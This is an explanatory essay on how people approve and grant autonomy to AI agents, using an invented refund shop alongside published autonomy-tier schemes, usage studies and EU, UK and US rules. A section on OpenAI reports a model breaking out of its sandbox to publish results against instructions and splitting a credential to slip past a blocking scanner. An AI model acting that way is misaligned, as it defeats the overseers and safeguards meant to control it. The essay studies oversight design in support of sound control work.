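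The estimate depends on which kinds of harmful proposals are planted. Suppose 18 of the 30 contained obvious errors, such as a limit of $50,000, and the manager caught them all. The other 12 had hidden side effects, and the manager caught six. The overall rate is still 80%, but the rate for hidden side effects is 50%, with an interval from 21% to 79%. The harmful proposals in the shop's queue look like the sound ones, so the lower rate applies to them. Past mistakes make good test proposals if enough details are changed that the manager doesn't recognize them.

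Planting one test a week also raises the share of harmful proposals from one in 20 to two in 21. Seeing more of them may make a manager more alert, so the measured rate could be higher than the rate without tests. Thirty tests at one a week also take seven months, so a fall in attention during the last month would hardly affect the total. Comparing the latest ten tests with earlier ones helps a little, but ten results are too few to show a small decline.

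Test proposals must stay out of the proposing program's record, since the program did not write them. The manager's reasons for rejecting them should also stay out of the program's instructions, which would otherwise accumulate constraints against changes it never proposed.

### Evidence that approval is more than a formality

Planted tests cover one card in 21, while the approval log covers every card. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft, uses the approval log to judge whether a person is really in control. It proposes a standard record of evidence for AI agents at financial firms. An *Agent Reliability Profile* states that an agent works reliably at a given level of autonomy, in a given setting, for given kinds of action and under given controls. Each part of the claim leads to tests that the agent could fail.

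The draft has five autonomy tiers, from T0 to T4. At T2, an agent carries out a multi-step task, and a person approves every material action. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a defined hazard. A firm can't claim T2 merely because its software asks for approval. Hsu and colleagues want to see how long people take to approve, how often they edit or reject a proposal, and whether the screen shows them what the action will affect and its consequences. They also ask for quality checks on a sample of reviews and for *habituation tests*, which are planted proposals that are wrong in some important way but would do no harm.

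If these records show that people approve by reflex, the agent counts as T3 whatever its settings are. A firm can therefore measure effective autonomy. The refund program is officially at step 3. If the log shows 20 approvals in two minutes, the manager spent an average of six seconds on cards that take ten minutes to read, and the program was in practice making the decisions.

An average approval time can mislead, though. If the manager approves 19 cards in six seconds each and leaves the twentieth open for 100 minutes over lunch, the average is about five minutes. Hsu and colleagues ask for the distribution of approval times, which would show that 19 of the 20 approvals took only six seconds.

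Edit and rejection rates have a different problem, because they fall when the program improves as well as when the manager is careless. If 5% of 299 proposals are harmful, a manager who stops 80% of harmful proposals would reject about 12. If the program improved until only 0.5% were harmful, the same manager would reject about one. A careless manager who stops only 13.6% would reject about two from the original program, so the log would look almost the same as the careful manager's log from the improved program. Thirty planted harmful proposals would distinguish the two managers, since the careful one should catch about 24 and the careless one about four.

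A Profile is also short-lived. A change of model that could alter the tested behaviour normally voids it, and in both of the draft's worked examples it lasts one month at most. The refund shop gets about 87 proposals in a month, and even a perfect record on all 87 supports only the claim that fewer than 3.4% of proposals are harmful. To support a stronger claim within the month, the shop would have to run the program on extra cases in a copy of its system. Such tests are quick, but they miss whatever the copy doesn't reproduce, such as customers who change their behaviour after the rule changes.

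Hsu and colleagues set no thresholds for approval times or rejection rates, and they say that how such figures relate to a tier still needs to be tested in practice. They also want safeguards to stop firms from using the results to punish the people whose work the logs record. They leave open whether tests of complacency predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases in real work.

The refund shop could look for an answer in its own records. Suppose the manager stops 31 harmful proposals in a year, and a full audit of the approved changes finds another 21. The manager then caught at most 60% of the real harmful proposals, since the audit may have missed some. If the same manager caught 80% of the planted ones, the planted ones were too easy to spot.

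## How autonomy is extended, and how it is withdrawn

Even a program with a good record should gain more freedom only when someone decides to grant it. The refund shop needs a written rule for that decision. Spelling corrections are a good place to start because the program files 12 a week, but only about one change to a payment limit.

Suppose every spelling correction currently needs a card, which is step 3 on the five-step scale. The rule for a move to step 4 might look like this:

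| Part of the rule | Entry |
|---|---|
| Kind of change | Replacing one misspelled word in a refund email |
| New freedom | From step 3 to step 4. Corrections go live at once. The manager gets a report every Monday and Thursday and can restore the old wording with one command. |
| Limits | Only in passages that a person has marked as containing no promises, amounts or dates. At most 15 corrections a week. |
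| Evidence required | The next 93 proposals of this kind, all from the current version of the program. An editor other than the manager rereads every one, including those the manager rejected. At most one may be harmful. |
| Who decides | The refunds manager and the head of customer service. Both must approve. |
| Trial period | Eight weeks, during which the editor rereads every correction that goes live |
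| Expiry | After six months, corrections return to step 3 unless both people approve again |
| Events that cancel the grant | A correction that changes a promise, an amount or a date; a second harmful correction within eight weeks; any installation outside the limits; a new model, new instructions or a new tool; two reports in a row that nobody acknowledges |

Few programs with a 5% harmful share would pass this 93-proposal trial, while most with a 1% share would.

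Reading 12 cards takes the manager two hours a week. If reading the reports instead takes half an hour, the shop saves $37.50 a week at $25 an hour. With a harmful share of 5%, the program would file 0.6 harmful corrections a week. If the manager would have caught all of them on cards and catches none in the reports, step 4 saves money only if the average harmful correction costs less than about $60. Wrongly telling every customer that they will get a refund could cost far more. The limits keep the program away from such sentences, and they probably protect the shop more than the record does.

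### Why silence must not raise a level

A step up changes what the release program will install, so it needs a card and express approval like any other change to the live rules. A mistaken approval of step 4 lets in harmful corrections for up to six months, which is more serious than the one wrong word in an email that results from mistakenly approving a single correction. Step 4 also depends on the manager reading the reports, and a manager who leaves the card unanswered may be away or overloaded. If an unanswered card raised the level, the program could gain autonomy just when nobody was checking its work.

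The proposing program shouldn't file this card, because it could keep filing it until someone gave in. The shop's test program can count the proposals and file the card when all 93 are complete. Once both people approve, one of them changes the table of levels by hand.

In *The Agentic Company OS* (2026), a design for companies that run on AI agents, each skill has its own autonomy level, stored in a file that the agents cannot edit. Only a person can raise a level, but a program that follows fixed rules may lower it after a severe decline in performance. The file's version history records every change. In *The Digital Apprentice*, the system also lowers a skill's level automatically when quality falls.

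In August 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Code more autonomy by default for some users. It showed a notice to people on its Pro, Max and Team plans who had never chosen a permission setting, then started their new sessions in auto mode. Enterprise customers still had to opt in at that point. The change probably protected users who approved prompts without reading them, but careful users who missed the notice lost a check without agreeing to it.

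### Why a step down should not wait

When one of the cancelling events occurs, the release program should return corrections to step 3 immediately. If that is a mistake and takes two weeks to fix, the shop loses three hours of the manager's time, worth $75. Waiting for approval would let the program keep making the same error, and the manager who must approve the change may have already ignored two reports.

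Strict triggers will sometimes withdraw autonomy from a good program. Over the roughly 96 corrections in the trial, a program with a 1% harmful share has a 25% chance of producing at least two harmful ones and losing the grant. At a 5% share, the chance is about 96%. The shop can accept a 25% chance of a false alarm for spelling corrections because going back to cards takes little effort.

A step down doesn't undo the changes already installed, so the editor should also reread every correction made since the last clean check. If the program has handed work to other programs, the shop must withdraw their permissions too, or a program at step 3 could still make changes through them. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes cancelling the active *tokens* (temporary credentials) all along the chain of delegation when an agent's reputation score suddenly falls.

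Lowering many levels at once can leave the manager with more cards than anyone can read with care. If the shop lets 180 of 200 weekly changes go live without a card, and switching to a new model cancels every grant, the manager goes from 20 cards a week to 200. It is safer to let most of the cards expire and to name in advance the few kinds of change, such as certificate renewals, that can't wait.

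### Two published schemes

AWS's *Closing the AI agent trust gap with graduated autonomy* describes setting an agent's autonomy by a score from 0 to 100, based on its last 50 actions. Accuracy counts for 25% of the score; safety, consistency and compliance for 20% each; and efficiency for 15%. The four tiers range from read-only access (0 to 40 points) to full access (91 to 100). To move up, an agent must score five points above the next tier's lower limit and stay there for a whole 50-action window. It drops a tier when its score falls to the lower limit of its current tier. The five-point gap stops an agent near a boundary from switching back and forth between tiers.

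AWS mentions no human approval for moving up, so the scoring formula matters a great deal. If accuracy is the share of tasks done correctly, an agent that failed eight of its last 50 tasks but had perfect scores on every other measure would score 96, enough to enter the top tier. However, an agent moves down immediately if its safety score falls below a set minimum, regardless of its other scores.

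The share of an agent's proposals that operators reject also caps its safety score, so an agent with 30% rejected can score at most 70. The cap relies on the operators' judgment, so it has no effect if a manager approves every proposal without reading it.

*Progressive Trust (PT) for Agentic AI Governance Systems* (Sato, 2026) requires a person to approve every increase in authority and forbids operators from turning that requirement off. It is a draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The draft is not itself a standard, and it expires on 24 November 2026.

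Sato's scheme gives an agent five scores between 0 and 1, each starting at 0.5. They measure whether its stated confidence matches its results, whether it asks for help at the right moments, how often it reaches its goals, how rarely it has to reverse its own actions, and whether it adapts after a refusal. The system can recommend more authority only if each score is based on at least 20 sessions, meets a set threshold and is not declining, and if there have been no serious bad signs in the past 30 days.

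| | AWS | Sato | The refund shop's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | A combined score over the last 50 actions | Five scores, each from at least 20 sessions | 93 proposals, all reread by an editor |
| Who raises the level | The score, with no human approval mentioned | A person | Two people |
| Effect of time | None | Without new evidence, half the distance from 0.5 disappears every 30 to 60 days | The grant ends after six months |
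| What lowers the level | A low score, a safety score below its floor, or a detected attempt to plant instructions | A low score, a serious event or long inactivity | Any event on the list |
| Does lowering need approval? | No | Yes, except in the least urgent cases | No |
| Test of the scheme | None reported | An example with illustrative figures | None; the shop is invented |

Sato's rule for reducing autonomy seems backwards. Operators may automate a reduction only at the lowest of three urgency levels, while the two higher levels always require a person's approval. One trigger for the highest level is an agent asking for urgent human help and getting no answer in time, and the reduction then has to wait for a human too. The draft's introduction, however, allows operators to automate reductions after strongly negative signs.

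Sato's scoring of requests for help also works badly when the approver is careless. By default, the system treats a request approved in under 30 seconds as trivial and marks the agent down for asking. A manager who spends six seconds on each request would therefore make a properly cautious agent look too cautious.

Reducing trust over time is easier to justify. In Sato's example, an agent's overall score falls from 0.87 to 0.71 after 45 days without work. The agent keeps its authority because no score has crossed the threshold for a reduction. But the draft also moves low scores back up towards 0.5 during inactivity, which contradicts its rule that a score must not rise without new evidence. A fixed expiry date is cruder, but it can't improve the standing of a bad agent that is inactive.

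*Trust Responsive Runtime Authorization for Agentic AI* (2026) goes further than an illustration by simulating a rule with separate thresholds for granting and withdrawing authority. All its ratings run from 0 to 1, and it calculates a score as:

**0.5 × trust + 0.3 × stability − 0.2 × risk**

An agent with perfect trust and stability scores 0.6 even at the highest risk, while one with middling trust and stability scores 0.4 at no risk. The weights and thresholds are design choices that nobody has fitted to real data, so the simulation can show how such a rule behaves but not whether it would make a real agent safer.

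### When the record has to start again

The 93 proposals are evidence about one version of the program. AWS warns that an agent can be accurate on Monday and unreliable on Tuesday after a change to its prompt or model. Its scheme therefore tests each changed version on cases with known answers, some of which simulate attacks. A single unauthorized action in an attack case blocks the release. But AWS doesn't describe resetting the score, so a version that passes would presumably keep the old version's tier. Sato also attaches the scores to the agent's identity and sets no rule for a new model.

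A full restart is the safest choice, but it takes a lot of time. If the supplier replaces the model every 13 weeks and collecting the evidence takes eight, spelling corrections can be at step 4 for at most five of every 13 weeks. A kind of change that comes up once a week would need nearly two years to reach 93 proposals, so it would never leave step 3. A full restart is probably right for payment limits but wasteful for spelling corrections.

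The alternative is to give the new version partial credit for the old version's record, and so a shorter trial. Suppose 1% of the old version's proposals were harmful, and nine in ten model updates leave that share unchanged. If a bad update raises the share to 20%, then 20 sound proposals in a row reduce the chance that this update is bad from 10% to about 0.2%. At 12 proposals a week, that takes less than two weeks. But if a bad update raises the share only to 5%, the chance that this update is bad is still nearly 5% after the same 20 proposals.

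A short trial is therefore likely to catch a badly broken version but miss one that is only slightly worse. It suits spelling corrections, where a small decline does little harm. For changes that move money, the shop should restart the count. Both calculations depend on a guess about how often updates go wrong, which the shop may have no good way to check.

The shop can make partial credit safer by running the new version on the old emails and giving the editor only the corrections that differ from the old version's. This takes minutes and covers hundreds of cases, though it can't show how the program will handle an unfamiliar kind of email.

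When the program gains a new tool, every grant that the tool could affect should go back to step 3 until someone has rewritten the grant's limits. Another count alone is not enough, because the tool can create risks that didn't exist when the shop set the old limits. For example, if the program gains access to customer reviews, a fraudster can write text that influences its proposals.

A new kind of case has a narrower effect. If the shop starts sending emails in French, the record for English corrections still counts, but French corrections start at step 3. Sato similarly recommends separate records for tasks that require different behaviour.

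### What people do without a rule

Many people give an agent more autonomy without following any rule. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 Claude Code sessions used fully automatic approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between its starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users.

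Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users check each action before it happens, so they have little reason to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. Within Anthropic, success on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that a typical instruction from an expert led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Sessions by people with at least intermediate expertise reached verified success 28% to 33% of the time, compared with 15% for novices. This suggests that people who know the subject can delegate more and still get better results. But the study measured knowledge of the task rather than experience with Claude Code, and success at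 a task doesn't mean the user would have stopped a harmful action.

The same figures could also show unexamined drift, in which people stop checking because nothing has gone wrong so far. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* points out that experienced users don't intervene much more often and still leave about 91% of turns uninterrupted. Users most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%). Stopping a dangerous action isn't among the five reasons Anthropic lists, although some corrections may have prevented harm.

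Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks. It also notes that Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so some of the rise in automatic approval may reflect users changing the setting to suit their preferences. The most experienced users may also have been unusual from the start. The data cover only people who joined after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the February study averaged about five a day.

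Anthropic estimates that, among its business customers and other developers, people had some part in 87% of the agent's actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Approving each step becomes impractical on long tasks, but a rule based on risk would probably not result in less human involvement on the hardest tasks.

Both interpretations are probably true of some users. The study can't show how common each is, because neither the approval rate nor the interruption rate measures what share of harmful actions people stop. The study also doesn't show that users checked the agent's record before giving it more freedom, which the refund shop's rule would require.

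### Access withdrawn and partly restored

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company took autonomy away from a model and later gave some of it back. The model could work alone for very long periods, and OpenAI had allowed limited internal use of it. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's internal Slack, but the instructions for the public benchmark it was working on said to submit results to GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox and then published its results on GitHub.

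In another case, a scanner detected a credential and blocked the model. The model then split the credential into two pieces, disguised them and reassembled them while its program was running. Each step could look acceptable on its own, so a person approving one command at a time might well have allowed them all.

OpenAI paused all internal access to the model. It then built new tests from the incidents, trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows the whole sequence of actions and can pause a session for the user to inspect. When OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. It then restored limited access and said it had seen no serious circumvention in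 the several weeks since.

OpenAI withdrew access before it had a remedy, and restored access only after testing the remedy on the failures that had led to the pause. This order would also work well for the refund shop, which could require a new test based on the harmful correction before it starts another count of 93.

But the evidence that the remedy worked is limited. OpenAI gives no detection rate, and safeguards designed around known incidents should do well when the company replays similar ones. One of the misses that OpenAI rated low severity was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on that machine, and it did no harm only because it timed out. The monitor can also cause approval fatigue, since the user may dismiss a pause as a false alarm. OpenAI says it has been tuning the system to interrupt less often.

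### How far the comparison with medical training goes

Hospitals have long given trainees autonomy in stages. In 2005 Olle ten Cate, a Dutch specialist in medical education, proposed organizing this around *entrustable professional activities*, units of work that a supervisor can hand over once a trainee is ready. On his scale, a trainee first observes, then works under direct supervision, then works with a supervisor on call, then works unsupervised, and finally supervises others.

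Much of this applies to the refund shop. Supervisors entrust one activity at a time, so a trainee who may admit patients alone can still need supervision for a procedure. People who have seen the trainee's work make the decision, and they consider whether the trainee knows when to ask for help. Sato's scheme is meant to measure whether an agent knows this too.

The comparison with a trainee fails when a supplier can replace the program overnight, because the new model may share little with the old one except its name, while a trainee keeps the same training and memory from one day to the next. An unchanged program doesn't lose skill over time, as a surgeon who hasn't operated for a year may, but the emails or customers it deals with may have changed.

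A trainee works in one place at a time, but a shop with 100 branches could run 100 copies of the same program, and all of them could make the same mistake on the same morning. The limit of 15 corrections a week should therefore cover all the copies together, and a serious error by one copy should cancel the grant for all of them.

Copying also makes testing and rollback easier. The shop can test a copy on thousands of old cases without risk to a customer, and it can refuse a new version until that test is finished. If the new version does badly, the shop can bring back the old one, as AWS's scheme does when an agent's safety score drops below the floor.

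## What rules require, and who answers for an approved change

The refund shop can set most of its own rules for approving changes. A company whose software screens job applicants, scores borrowers or reads X-rays has less freedom, because laws on AI, personal data and medical devices cover the software's decisions or updates. The two European laws that people often cite as requiring a human in the loop do not require a person to approve every change to an automated system.

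### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act of 2024 places its heaviest duties on *high-risk* systems, such as those that sort job applications or assess people's credit. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text on human oversight. The *provider*, the company that develops the system, must design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

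- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar, so that it halts in a safe state.

A system that acts by itself while a trained person watches it could meet all five requirements of Article 14, so the article allows management by exception as well as management by consent. Article 14 covers the system's operation and has no rule about who approves an update.

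The requirement on automation bias is weak. It sets no minimum detection rate, and a provider could arguably meet it with a page of training material. The Straits Times points out that many people trust machines even when warned not to.

Article 14 does require express approval for *remote biometric identification*, which means recognising people at a distance, for example by matching faces in a crowd against a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. This is no action by default, because nobody may act on the match if one of the two never responds. But the rule doesn't apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, and a false match can do great harm in those fields.

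None of these duties applies yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include hiring and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

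These rules apply to a system already in use by then only if its design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. A manager who approves a major redesign of an old hiring system in 2028 could therefore bring the whole system under the Act. A long series of small approved changes might do the same, which is another reason to track the cumulative change.

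A program that proposes refund rules is almost certainly not high-risk. However, the Commission can add uses to Annex III, and an addition takes effect unless the European Parliament or the Council of the EU objects within a three-month veto window.

### When human involvement does not count

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions, such as when the person has explicitly consented. A company might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee click "approve" on each decision.

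The *Guidelines on Automated individual decision-making and Profiling* (2017) come from the Article 29 Working Party, then the EU's advisory body of data protection regulators. They state that a company can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts solely automated decisions, "by fabricating human involvement". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the computer's result without influencing it, the decision is still solely automated.

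Spain's data protection regulator, the AEPD, says in *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions* that a reviewer needs authority, suitable training, independence, and the means to do the job. A prison officer who can't alter a computer's prediction that an inmate will reoffend lacks authority. A reviewer lacks independence if the organization limits how many decisions they may dispute or penalizes them for disputing any. The means include time. Someone who must check a hundred 100-page reports a day would have to read 21 pages a minute.

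UK law uses a similar test. *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM*, from the UK's data protection regulator (the ICO), defines a decision as solely automated if no human is meaningfully involved. *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), part of the Data Protection Act, now applies the same definition to the police and other law-enforcement bodies.

The Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) describes an earlier ICO warning that decisions may count as solely automated if reviewers routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output. Careful reviewers who routinely agree with a very good system could use their written reasons and their results on planted tests to show that they did.

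UK and EU rules on automated decisions may be diverging. The ICO's draft guidance of March 2026, quoted in Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance*, describes a shift from prohibiting such decisions, with exceptions, to giving people a right to challenge them, with safeguards. In the EU, member states' first compromise draft of a wider reform left out a proposal to weaken Article 22 of the GDPR, according to *The Digital Omnibus*, an article by the digital rights group EDRi.

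A decision may count as automated even if a person makes the final choice. In the SCHUFA case of December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies on it decisively. Calculating a risk score for a decision card could amount to the same thing in practice if the manager always approves changes that score below 30 and rejects those that score above it.

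Article 22 also applies to decisions about individuals, whereas the manager approves rules. Suppose the manager approves a rule in October that lets a program close the accounts of suspected fraudsters. When the program closes a particular account in December, the manager takes no part in that decision. If the closure affects the customer seriously enough, Article 22 could apply even though the manager reviewed the rule carefully. A software update that leads to no such decision falls outside Article 22, even if nobody reviewed it.

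### Changes that a regulator approves in advance

US medical device law is more relevant to the refund shop's problem because it deals with changes to a system. Manufacturers often need the FDA's permission before they significantly change a device. Since December 2022, the law has let the FDA authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, which describes changes the manufacturer plans to make. Changes that follow the plan need no new application.

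Suppose a company sells software that marks possible fractures on X-rays for a doctor to check, and wants to retrain it for new scanners. The FDA's guidance for AI software, first finalised in December 2024, recommends a three-part plan. The entries in the last column are invented.

| Part of the plan | What it covers | The fracture software |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | Each planned change, in enough detail to test it, and how the company will release it | Retrain the software on images from two new scanner models |
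| Modification protocol | How the company will handle data, retrain, test and release, with pass marks set in advance | Find at least 95% of fractures in 2,000 images kept out of training, with no decline on older scanners |
| Impact assessment | The benefits and risks of each change, alone and together, and how the protocol controls the risks | Retraining may help with new scanners but cause errors on old ones |

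The plan covers only changes that it describes and that meet their pass marks. It generally can't cover a new intended use, such as letting the software diagnose fractures without a doctor. Changes outside the plan fall under the ordinary rules and may need a new application. Changing the plan itself generally requires a new application, which stops a company from widening its own permission.

The FDA no longer reviews each update, but separate quality rules still require the manufacturer to review and approve design changes before putting them into use. Similarly, the AI Act doesn't require a new assessment when a high-risk system that continues to learn changes in ways the provider specified at the first assessment.

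A plan of this kind is like the refund shop's pre-approved classes of change, except that it attaches a test to each class. The shop's shared budget for small changes, which depends on a rerun of old claims, works similarly.

### Guidance on AI agents from Singapore

Guidance written for agents is more direct about what people should approve. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, which has more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, includes a companion report on managing the risks of agents. In it, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) conclude that people can't approve every action once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions. They recommend human decisions at defined points, chosen by how risky, reversible and sensitive the action is.

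They quote the governance framework of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), which names four triggers for human approval. These translate fairly easily to the refund shop:

| IMDA's trigger | Example in the refund shop |
|---|---|
| High-stakes decisions | The $200 limit, which could cost $20,000 in a bad month |
| Irreversible actions | Any rule that pays out money |
| Outlier behaviour | Ten proposals about the same rule in a week, when there is usually one |
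| Boundaries that the user sets | An increase of more than $5 above the last figure a person approved |

Taken strictly, the second trigger would send even a $2 increase to the manager, because the shop can't recover the refunds. The shop still has to decide how large an irreversible loss must be to justify a person's time.

Bengio and colleagues also favour *graduated autonomy*, in which developers relax approval requirements as an agent demonstrates its reliability. Their principle on human oversight gives no figure for how much evidence is enough. They acknowledge that governance and regulation have not caught up with how developers grant and adjust autonomy.

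Much of the evidence for limiting human approval to certain actions comes from companies that sell agents. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that could use websites, asked for confirmation before actions with real-world consequences, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some tasks. Microsoft told a US government consultation that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. In the same consultation, Perplexity and Anthropic named approval fatigue as a core weakness of human approval. These companies benefit when their products ask for approval less often, so their agreement is not independent proof. However, the experiments on detection rates do support the concern about fatigue.

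Singapore's financial regulator, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), takes a similar approach. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times column by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, describes two MAS documents. In its guidelines on AI risk, MAS urges financial firms to apply controls in proportion to their exposure and their use of AI. In a separate framework, it explains how to authorise and record agents' actions and when to escalate them to a person.

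The column cites a McKinsey estimate that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer-service agent, and the AI model's processing only 20% to 25%. At those shares, halving the oversight would cut variable costs by more than a third, so a bank has a strong reason to call a check unnecessary. Pan wants banks to be able to explain which risk each check controls. For the $200 proposal, the head of fraud's approval protects the fraud check. A second approval for a spelling correction would have no such purpose.

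Pan adds that accountability may still require a check even if the reviewer rarely intervenes. That is reasonable only if the reviewer is the right person to hold accountable.

### The approver as a crumple zone

The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the position of a person who takes the blame for a machine's failure. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, but in Elish's version the person takes the damage and shields everyone else involved. In a 2019 paper that The Straits Times quotes, she warns that a person in a complex automated system may bear "the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities" when the system fails. This can happen whether or not the designers intended it.

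Suppose the refund manager now gets 200 cards a week, has one eight-hour day to answer them, and must clear the queue by Friday. The AEPD wrote its four conditions for decisions about individuals, but they also work as a test of this job.

| Condition | 20 cards a week | 200 cards a week, all due by Friday |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The manager can reject any card | The same |
| Training | Enough to judge refunds, if the card shows side effects | The same |
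| Independence | Nobody minds a slow answer | Each careful review puts the deadline at risk |
| Means | 24 minutes a card | 2.4 minutes a card |

A card takes about ten minutes to read, so the manager in the second job doesn't have enough time to review them all and probably isn't independent enough either. If ten of the 200 proposals each week are harmful and the manager catches 13.6% of them, the rate Anthropic found for coding commands, almost nine go live. After a year, the manager has approved about 450 harmful changes. When one of them costs the shop $20,000, the log records who approved it and when, but not who set the Friday deadline.

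However, with no action by default, the manager can read 48 cards properly in a day and let the other 152 expire. An operator in the middle of an emergency often lacks that option, and the manager would lack it too under a veto window, where unread changes go ahead. If the shop accepts the expired cards, a manager who approves all 200 unread deserves much of the blame, but if it would penalise the manager for the backlog, most of the blame belongs to whoever set the deadline.

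### The case for a named approver

The opposing view is that without a named approver, nobody answers for the change. The shop can't meaningfully discipline a program. After a loss, the program's developers can blame the shop's data, the model's supplier can blame the developers' instructions, and the shop can blame the supplier. A named person can't shift responsibility so easily. They also have a reason to read the card and the authority to reject the change, as Frances Kelsey had when she refused to approve thalidomide.

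This argument is strongest where the approver has real control. It does little to justify naming one person as the approver of 200 cards when that person is 25 hours short of the time needed to read them. The recent approval experiments by Anthropic, Yan, and Hossain and colleagues also provide no direct evidence for it, because they did not test whether people catch more harmful requests when they know they will have to answer for the result.

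European law mostly holds companies responsible. Under Article 22 of the GDPR, the organization that controls the personal data must provide meaningful review. The AI Act's fines apply to operators, such as the providers of AI systems and the businesses that use them. Its Article 14 describes what human overseers must be able to do but sets no penalties for them. A company therefore keeps its duties under these laws when it names an employee to review changes, though the employee can still lose a bonus, a reputation or a job.

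Amazon reportedly requires senior engineers to sign off their junior colleagues' AI-assisted changes. A senior engineer who knows the code and has time to read it can catch mistakes that a junior colleague would miss, and it is fair to hold that engineer responsible for the result. But if the same engineer has to sign off dozens of changes between other tasks, the rule mainly determines who gets blamed when something goes wrong.

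Which of these is closer to the truth depends on how many changes each senior engineer signs, whether Amazon reduces their other work, and what happens to those who refuse. In June 2026, Amazon's Eric Brandwine publicly discussed how human approval fails when people stop paying attention. The Straits Times mentions an eight-month study at a US technology company where generative AI raised productivity but brought fatigue, burnout and weaker decisions.

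According to the newspaper's column, an illusion of human control can be more dangerous than clearly having no control. That is plausible if a company drops its tests and limits because it trusts the senior engineer to catch everything. If the company keeps those safeguards, a weak sign-off adds little protection but probably does less damage.

### Dividing the responsibility

The refund shop can keep a named approver without making that person answer for everything by deciding in advance who is responsible for each part of the process.

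| What went wrong | Who answers for it |
|---|---|
| The card showed the lost fraud check, and the manager had time to read it | The manager |
| The card left out the fraud check | Whoever maintains the list of dependencies |
| The manager had 2.4 minutes for a ten-minute card | Whoever set the number of cards and the deadline |
| The release program installed a different text from the one approved | Whoever maintains the release program |
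| A harmful change went live within pre-approved limits | The people who approved the limits |

More than one row can apply. A manager who knows there isn't enough time and says nothing shares responsibility with the person who set the deadline. Dividing responsibility this way works only if people record the facts before anything goes wrong, because everyone involved will remember the workload differently after a $20,000 loss.

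The log should show how many cards the manager had to answer that week, how much time the shop allowed for them, and who set both figures. The card's hash already establishes what the manager could see. The shop should also let the manager mark cards as unread without a penalty. If 152 of the 200 cards expire marked as unread, the person who set the workload has to explain why.
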